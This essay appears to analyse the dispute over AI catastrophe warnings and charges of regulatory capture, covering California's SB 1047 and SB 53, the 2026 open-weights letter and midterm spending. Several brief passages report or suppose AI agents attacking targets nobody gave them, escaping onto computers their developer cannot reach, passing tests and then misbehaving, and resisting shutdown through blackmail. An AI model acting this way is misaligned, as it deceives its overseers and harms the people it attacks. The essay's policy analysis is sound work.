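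In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in it that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Both groups also agreed that nobody has solved alignment. Unlike Huang's 0% estimate, their shared position has practical consequences, because they agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

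Each side needs to commit to its predictions in advance, because most incidents can be explained in more than one way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades loss of control from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental failure of control, and lists the Hugging Face attack as its first sign of trouble. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts the same attack in a much more familiar category, the "normal accident", which is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the kind of failure that complex, tightly connected systems produce sooner or later. The results below would be harder for both sides to claim as support.

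| Question | Would support the warnings | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents attack targets nobody gave them? | More capable models do so more often, despite better training | The rate falls close to zero and stays there as models improve |
| Can developers detect deception? | Models pass every test, then misbehave in real use | Outside teams reliably find deception that others have planted |
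| Can people stop escaped agents? | Agents run for weeks on computers their developer cannot reach | Defenders shut them down quickly every time |
| Do models help novices make pathogens? | In controlled trials, novices with a model succeed where others fail | Trials with the newest models find no difference |
| Can AI take over AI research? | Progress keeps accelerating after people step back | Progress slows without people or real-world experiments |

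There is already some evidence on the first question, and it supports the warnings. GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulation far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though this compares only two models. Even if every result in the middle column were observed, the step from unstoppable agents to human extinction would still depend on argument.

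## The claim that the warnings serve commercial interests

A company that sells a closed model would gain from rules its rivals could not afford to follow, and would gain more if governments outlawed free models of similar quality. Andreessen, Ng, LeCun and Zuckerberg have all suggested that this incentive helps explain why people hear so much about AI catastrophe. On their account, closed laboratories exaggerate the danger, and frightened legislators respond with rules that push open models out of the market.

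This is usually called regulatory capture, though the term is broader. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. LeCun's version goes back to the economist George Stigler, who described in 1971 how established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. But a company can also capture policy by persuading legislators not to regulate it, so the charge could apply to either side of the open-weights dispute.

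### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known form of the accusation is in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which borrows an idea economists use to explain reform movements. When the United States banned alcohol, devout Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who will make more money if regulation creates "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers hoped it would break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says those banks are now much larger.

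Andreessen says the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and that it is not enough to impugn people's motives. On extinction, he argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that the warnings are unscientific because nobody says what would falsify them. But much of what he says about extinction concerns motives. He gives three explanations for the warnings: some AI developers confess guilt to make their work sound important, safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and the movement has become an apocalyptic cult.

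The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that shouting about a cult does not answer the question. He also checked Andreessen's link for people "paid to attack AI" and reported that it led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

The essay covers four other fears. Andreessen thinks that attempts to stop AI from producing harmful text will lead to censorship. He expects AI to create jobs, because cheaper goods leave people with more money to spend on other things. He does not expect AI to increase inequality, because its owners will earn most by selling it to everyone. The only fear he shares is that AI will help bad people do bad things, which he would address through existing criminal law and AI-based defences. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins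 the AI race, so he wants companies to build as fast as they can, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

### The charges of October 2023

Ng made the accusation in an interview with the Australian Financial Review, shortly before the British government's AI summit. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. In Andreessen's terms, this makes Hinton a Baptist. LeCun was still accusing the companies, but by calling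 the help inadvertent he conceded that some of the most influential warnings do not come from a commercial scheme.

LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He wrote that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim* reports that Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hassabis wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

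Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, also said that big companies were exploiting the fear of extinction. But she and other critics of the industry think the fear distracts people from copyright theft and lost jobs. She thinks the warnings help companies escape regulation, while LeCun thinks they lead to too much of it. Different companies might pursue different strategies, but one strategy can hardly aim at both outcomes.

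### LeCun's explanations of Amodei

LeCun has since focused on Amodei, but his account of Amodei's motives has varied. In June 2025 he said that Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex" and was "deluded" about the dangers, according to The Decoder. In June 2026, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he called Anthropic part of a lobby that opposes open-source AI because it believes the technology is intrinsically dangerous (Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*). On 22 November he again accused Amodei of bad faith, writing that Amodei had been hyping the dangers since GPT-2 so that governments would make open models illegal "and *he* would stay in control". He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism".

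LeCun has portrayed Amodei as both a "Baptist", who is deluded about the danger but sincere, and a "bootlegger", who profits from the warnings. The evidence LeCun gave in November does not show which he is. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, when Amodei worked there, and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning turned out to be exaggerated, but the episode is weak evidence of a plan to outlaw open models, because OpenAI released the weights within nine months.

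LeCun also wrote that Amodei left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control. Amodei has said that he and his co-founders had strong convictions about where larger and larger models would lead. Both could be true, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous will want a say in how people build it.

LeCun compared Amodei to the Ottoman Empire, which he said had banned printing in Arabic to keep control of dogma. NDTV (2026) notes that the history is more complicated. Printers in Aleppo were already using Arabic type in 1706, the sultan authorised a press in the capital in 1727, and historians have questioned some accounts of the earlier bans.

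### What a lobbying strategy would predict

Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and the same question applies to his own hypothesis. If the warnings are meant to obtain favourable rules, they should come mainly from people who would profit from those rules. These people should also support bills that hurt their competitors, and stop issuing warnings when doing so begins to cost them money.

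The claim fits poorly with the record of who gives the warnings. Bengio and Russell are university professors, and Hinton gave up a job at Google. Fear of AI is also much older than the companies. Andreessen himself says that this is not the first panic about AI, and links to an article about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

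The heads of most of the largest technology companies have played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. If frightening people were a good way for big technology companies to make money, Nadella and Bezos would have reason to do it. However, the strategy might suit only the few companies with the best closed models.

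The laboratories' positions on particular rules are more mixed. In 2024 OpenAI and Google joined Meta in opposing SB 1047, the California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill cautious support. Early that year Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for developers of general-purpose models. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed using rules to affect competition. One of the three said that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs billions. Another thought companies had not yet sold enough for such barriers to be a goal, though that reason has weakened since 2024.

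In 2026 the closed laboratories moved closer to what LeCun had predicted. By mid-July Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had each proposed outside scrutiny of the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026):

- Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the first day.
- Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would start with voluntary reviews and could later make them compulsory.
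- Altman wants an international forum led by the United States, which would certify companies and countries.

Axios points out that all three companies already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with one. The proposals are what one would expect either from executives who want to keep rivals out or from executives who believe their own warnings.

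The laboratories' position on open weights is a better test, because LeCun says the campaign's purpose is to outlaw them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed the letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not, though Amodei denied ever seeking a ban. So two of the three companies LeCun accused in 2023 have publicly opposed the policy he said they wanted. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI also signed a petition calling for tools for slowing down automated AI development. Signing commits a company to little, however, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

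Altman's statements partly fit the prediction that the warnings should stop once they hurt the company's business. By November 2023, when OpenAI was rich and regulators were paying attention, he was saying that he did not think humanity would go extinct. This makes more sense if he had used fear to attract money and staff than if he wanted strict rules, which had just become a real possibility. He may also simply have changed his mind.

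The prediction fits Anthropic less well. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models because they were so good at finding flaws in software. According to Xataka, the restrictions stopped even the company's own non-American employees from using Fable 5. Anthropic has continued its warnings. A critic could reply that the restrictions are excellent publicity for its models. But if silence, opposition to a bill, support for a bill and lost sales all count as evidence of a scheme, the accusation is as hard to falsify as Andreessen says the warnings are.

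### The accusers' interests

The people who play down the danger also have commercial interests. Il Foglio notes that Nvidia's market grows as AI spreads beyond the few big American cloud companies. Nvidia has also committed $26 billion to building its own open models. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. Huang's company would therefore own the main site for distributing the open models he defends.

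Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is frank about its commercial interest in open-source AI, which the description of one of its podcasts calls "not just ideology, but business strategy."

The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg, with LeCun's support, tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings about AI at a meeting in 2014, before Meta had any open models to protect. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. In July 2026 Zuckerberg used the phrase "regulatory capture" about a voluntary testing scheme that the White House was planning. Yet Meta had released Muse Spark as a closed system and cited security as the reason. If citing danger to keep a model closed is a sign of bad faith, the same criticism applies to Meta.

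Open-model companies have also sought favourable rules. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues also list Andreessen and LeCun among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. None of this shows that the advocates are insincere. Mitchell, Jordan and Narayanan doubt the extinction warnings although they have no open model to sell, and Bengio, who gives such warnings, has no closed one.

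### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, supports light federal rules in place of state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* with spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

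| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

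Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the two success rates are not comparable. Some donors also gave far more than the table suggests. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the election contributions of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, though some of that money may not have been related to AI. Meta set up a separate committee, partly to fight state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

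Andreessen accuses closed laboratories of wanting a cartel, yet he and Brockman, OpenAI's president, are funding the same campaign against stricter rules. Unless OpenAI is working against its president, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company uses fear to get such rules.

Anthropic's donations fit the accusation better, since it is paying to elect people who will regulate its industry. But New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, applied only to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue as the legislature passed it, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Such a law puts duties on Anthropic and exempts small start-ups, which is the reverse of the pattern Stigler described.

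### What a motive does to a warning

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An independent expert then warns her about it. She believes this expert would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Her new estimate should be

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

If she then learns that the expert sells a competing model and would have given the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, her estimate should go back to 10%. It should not fall to zero, because an uninformative warning is not evidence of safety. Likewise, if Huang would call the danger nonsense either way, his doing so should not change her estimate.

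The objection about commercial motives applies only to claims that people accept on someone's word. Russell's argument about the coffee robot would be just as good or bad if Anthropic had paid for it. Other researchers can rerun an experiment on blackmail or shutdown and find the mistakes in it. Motive matters more when a company holds most of the evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost unaided. Outsiders had to rely largely on the company's account, so LeCun had some reason to be suspicious. The remedy is for outsiders to see the evidence, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face break-in.

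### Fixed costs and impossible conditions

The accusation is most convincing when it concerns the effect of rules rather than the motives behind them, because rules can help large companies even if the people issuing the warnings are sincere. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* notes that large companies have compliance departments, while small start-ups and open-source developers do not. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, told TheWrap that doomers might be helping big companies "unintentionally".

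If certifying a model cost $5 million regardless of who made it, that would be 0.025% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 25% for one that earns $20 million. A university group that gives its model away would have no revenue to pay with. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a large company might want its current practices written into law, because it would pay almost nothing extra while its competitors had to catch up.

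Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. If the rule applied only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, certification would never cost a company more than 5% of its revenue. Public funding for tests would help too.

Exempting small developers from a rule does not protect them if no open developer can comply with it. If a law requires companies to monitor every user or withdraw a model on demand, Meta cannot comply once it has published the weights, however much it spends. A start-up that builds on Meta's models would then lose its supplier, even if the law exempted the start-up itself. A requirement to test models before release is different, because open developers can run the tests as well as closed ones can, though they have fewer options when a model fails.

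## How the framing was used in lawmaking, from SB 1047 to the 2026 open-weights letter

Opponents of California's SB 1047 said it would hold developers responsible for open models they could no longer control, in order to prevent dangers that belonged in science fiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Ng celebrated. But Newsom did not dismiss the dangers when he explained his veto, and exactly a year later he signed a lighter law addressing largely the same ones.

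### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that both houses passed that August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but not the $100 million threshold, which would only rise with inflation.

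The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it;
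- other harms of similar gravity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere, so it was concerned with marginal risk. It also excluded harm that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) sets out developers' duties under the bill. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

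The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a duty that legislators rewrote several times. Early wording, reproduced in TheZvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, covered every copy in the possession of "a person", which could have meant anyone who had downloaded the model. An amendment limited it to developers and operators of large computing clusters, and exempted models that people could obtain under a standard licence. Wiener said the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify this, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The final text covers training, and models and copies "controlled by a developer".

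Under SB 1047, an open developer would not have had to switch off copies that other people held. But its duty of care would still have covered those copies, including some modified ones, and its tests would have had to allow for people removing the safeguards. Since removing them can cost less than $200, the developer could not have relied on refusals to make a model safe and would have needed a model that lacked the dangerous ability. This would have put open developers at a disadvantage to closed ones, but only for models that could help cause a disaster once their safeguards were removed.

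### What opponents called the risks

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and among the bill's bluntest opponents, called the safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He said legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns", but a moment later called it only "highly unlikely" that models would produce weapons by themselves or turn into Skynet, the hostile network in the *Terminator* films. He also accepted that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, which is close to one of the harms the bill was written to prevent.

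In June 2024, LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", according to The Nation (2024). VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that LeCun considered fears of catastrophic AI risk premature, while Hinton supported the bill. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quotes a critic who blamed "the illusion of 'existential risks'" on "a handful of delusional think tanks".

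Trade associations used similar words for different complaints. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first case. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) complained that developers would have to write "speculative fiction" to certify their models. Someone who took the danger seriously could have shared this objection to the paperwork.

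The most influential version probably came from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she said the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited Kapoor and colleagues when she said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. They had found the evidence thin, though that does not show that the risk is small.

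Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, complained that some opponents regularly dismissed supporters as "doomers" with "science fiction" fears. He wrote that the bill dealt with dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and that *Terminator* risks, whatever one thought of them, were not its focus. He also listed nine other bills before the legislature on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems, and noted that some companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some of those. California usually passes separate bills for separate problems, so the objection that SB 1047 ignored present harms was weak.

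Four days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. They now described its subject more fully and accurately, as "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

However, Wiener's account was slightly oversimplified. The bill's findings do not mention extinction, but its definition of critical harm includes crimes by a model acting largely on its own. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a favourable analysis by legislative staff, described the bill as a framework for oversight given the risk of "loss of control" that might end in "human extinction". One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Opponents therefore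 had some reason to connect the bill with extinction, even though most of its text would make sense to someone who thought extinction impossible.

### The disputed claims and the text

Several well-known objections described an earlier draft, and others did not fit any draft.

| Objection | What the bill said |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that nobody could misuse a model (Midha) | They had to take reasonable care and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk |
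| Developers answer for any misuse, even of modified copies (Midha) | They answered only for critical harm that they had caused or materially enabled, though some modified copies counted |
| Executives could go to jail (Midha) | An earlier draft required a statement under penalty of perjury; the final duty to submit a statement does not mention perjury |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model falls under the law (a16z) | The duties applied to the original developer and to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning |
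| Developers must be able to turn a model off at any time (House Science Committee Democrats) | Only the copies they controlled |

Midha also said that the limit of 10²⁶ operations would soon catch many small companies, because improving algorithms would let models reach the same ability with far fewer operations. But a model that needs fewer operations is less likely to cross the limit. Cheaper computing could bring more developers above 10²⁶, though the $100 million minimum would then exempt them.

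His interviewer added that the bill would have treated an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s as a threat to national security. Export controls at the time limited a computer's operations per second, whereas SB 1047 counted the total operations in a training run. A G4 performed about a billion operations a second, so it would have needed roughly three billion years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

a16z's formal letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), is more careful but makes a similar mistake. It says that at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that limit applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, not to training one from scratch. The letter also complains both that the bill reached developers outside California and that developers could escape it by leaving the state.

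Some of the firm's criticism was right at the time and seems to have improved the bill. The June draft set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning limit, and the final version added the $10 million minimum. The firm also made a sensible objection to the perjury clause, arguing that executives who had to swear to the size of uncertain risks would list every conceivable disaster, which would make their statements useless. Legislators dropped the clause.

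Lofgren's letter also made a better argument than the one about hypothetical risks. She pointed out that there were no standardised tests for whether a model could cause critical harm, so developers could not be sure they were complying. Wiener replied that draft federal guidance existed, and that legislators who waited for settled standards would never pass anything. A duty of reasonable care can work before the standards are complete, as it does in other areas of law, but companies bear the uncertainty until courts or regulators say what is reasonable.

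### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also wanted rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

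| Argument against the bill | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|
| The risks are science fiction | Rejected: California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" |
| The law should regulate uses, not models | Partly accepted |
| The science of AI safety is not ready | Partly accepted, but "safety protocols must be adopted" |
| The bill would hurt small developers | Not among his main reasons; he objected that it left small models out |
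| The bill would hurt open models | Not mentioned |
| Only Washington should act | Rejected: a California law might be warranted |

The objection about small models is an odd reason for a veto that start-up investors had asked for, because a governor who took the objection seriously would want a broader law, which would cover more start-ups.

A few days later Ng announced "We won!" His letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), called for rules "based on science, not science-fiction" and quoted Newsom on the need for evidence. It did not quote Newsom's statement that he disagrees with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

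Ng also highlighted Newsom's praise for federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same eight words in her August letter. Newsom's staff may have taken them from her, or both may have used a stock phrase, but the match suggests that the demand for evidence reached the governor and the talk of hypothetical existential risks did not.

Newsom's veto message gives his public reasons, which may not be all of them. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, says a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The message doesn't show how much their opposition influenced Newsom, though he begins it by noting that California is home to 32 of the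 world's 50 leading AI companies.

### Washington turns to opportunity

Lofgren had also relied on the July 2024 federal report on open weights, in which the telecommunications agency advised against restricting them for the time being. The report supports her concern for open models, but it doesn't settle the case against SB 1047, because the agency also wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. Tests before release are one way to collect that evidence.

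The Trump administration took a much harder line against talk of safety. Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this didn't mean ignoring every safety concern. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andreessen had made the same argument about bootleggers. The question is a good one, but the answer will differ from one rule to another.

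The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It encouraged open-source and open-weight models because start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data need them, and because American models could become a global standard. It let developers decide whether to release their models. But it also called for testing powerful models for cyber and biological dangers, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and researching how to control AI systems. The administration would have had no reason to ask for these measures if it thought the dangers were fictional. It had rejected the tone of the warnings and some of the proposed rules, but kept some of the work on the risks.

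In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

The history of SB 1047 does not fit the second charge well. The sponsors of Wiener's bill were non-profit groups, and Anthropic asked for weaker provisions before giving the bill cautious support. Anthropic did support state rules by the time Sacks wrote, having endorsed a second California bill. But that bill's main duties applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it was poorly suited to harming start-ups. Most state AI bills that year dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and automated decisions, which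 have little to do with fear of extinction.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, rivalry with China was the main threat to open models in Washington. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that investors were alarmed and policymakers talked of cracking down on Chinese AI. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models, both for security reasons and to slow the spread of Chinese ones.

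On 24 July, a week after the release of Kimi K3, 25 companies and groups published a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that Huang shared the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

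Constantin noted that the three biggest companies missing from the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. The idea that closed laboratories were behind the threat persisted. IT-Online introduced the letter by saying that OpenAI was lobbying for more restrictions, although the list of signatories it printed included OpenAI.

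The letter makes five main arguments for open weights:

- *Access.* Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own, and can keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems.
- *Competition.* When many organisations can adapt a model, they compete in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models, which lowers prices.
- *Control for customers.* A business can keep its data and its improvements to a model, and does not depend on one supplier.
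- *Defence.* Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities.
- *Scrutiny.* Outsiders can find faults in an open model, while closed ones can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The first three arguments are economic and would hold whether or not AI is dangerous. In the last two, the signatories accept that it can be. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that governments should not respond by prohibiting open weights. The letter contains nothing about doomers, science fiction or extinction, although Huang called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview the same month.

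The 2026 open-weights letter asks the government for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and for shared datasets and testing tools. It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The signatories call this an ordinary technique and say narrow legal measures should deal with unlawful copying. Distillation was a sensitive subject because the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic, according to the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. TechRadar called it "vague and general enough" to support several readings, which must have made it easier to sign.

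The 2026 open-weights letter opposes "premature" restrictions but does not say what would make a restriction timely. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a milder form of the complaint that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical ones. That means waiting for the first serious harm, which is much riskier with pathogens than with hacking. The letter also argues against a ban without saying whether developers should have to test a model before publishing its weights, the policy Amodei proposed in a statement the same month. A company could consistently support both the letter and mandatory testing.

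Zuckerberg, whose company signed the letter, was less diplomatic in 2026 and complained that his rivals' talk about AI was filled with doom. But he did not treat the dangers as imaginary in his own products. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if he thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait, but those who want common rules doubt that every company will do so.

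### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from experts including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In their June 2025 report, the experts recommended more openness from developers and said that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had been growing. Wiener based much of SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

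| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Extra duties for large companies | None | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Model acting outside human control | Included | Included |
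| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | For copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |

The new law mainly requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill set no specific standards for managing the risks. An open developer can comply as easily as a closed one, because none of these duties requires control over a model after release.

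SB 53 still covers models that evade human control, the danger that opponents of SB 1047 had most often called fictional. Their campaign may have helped to weaken what developers must do, but it did not persuade California lawmakers to leave loss of control out of the law.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have stopped large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after legislators accepted changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act now applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, rather than those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*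 (2026).

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Many senators were worried about children's safety, artists' rights or the powers of the states, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on extinction risk. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not repeal them.

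The White House then moved some way towards the companies' critics. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. Outside audits were among the duties in SB 1047 that SB 53 had left out. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so Huang and Zuckerberg would risk little by signing it even if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

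### Framing, cost, money and China

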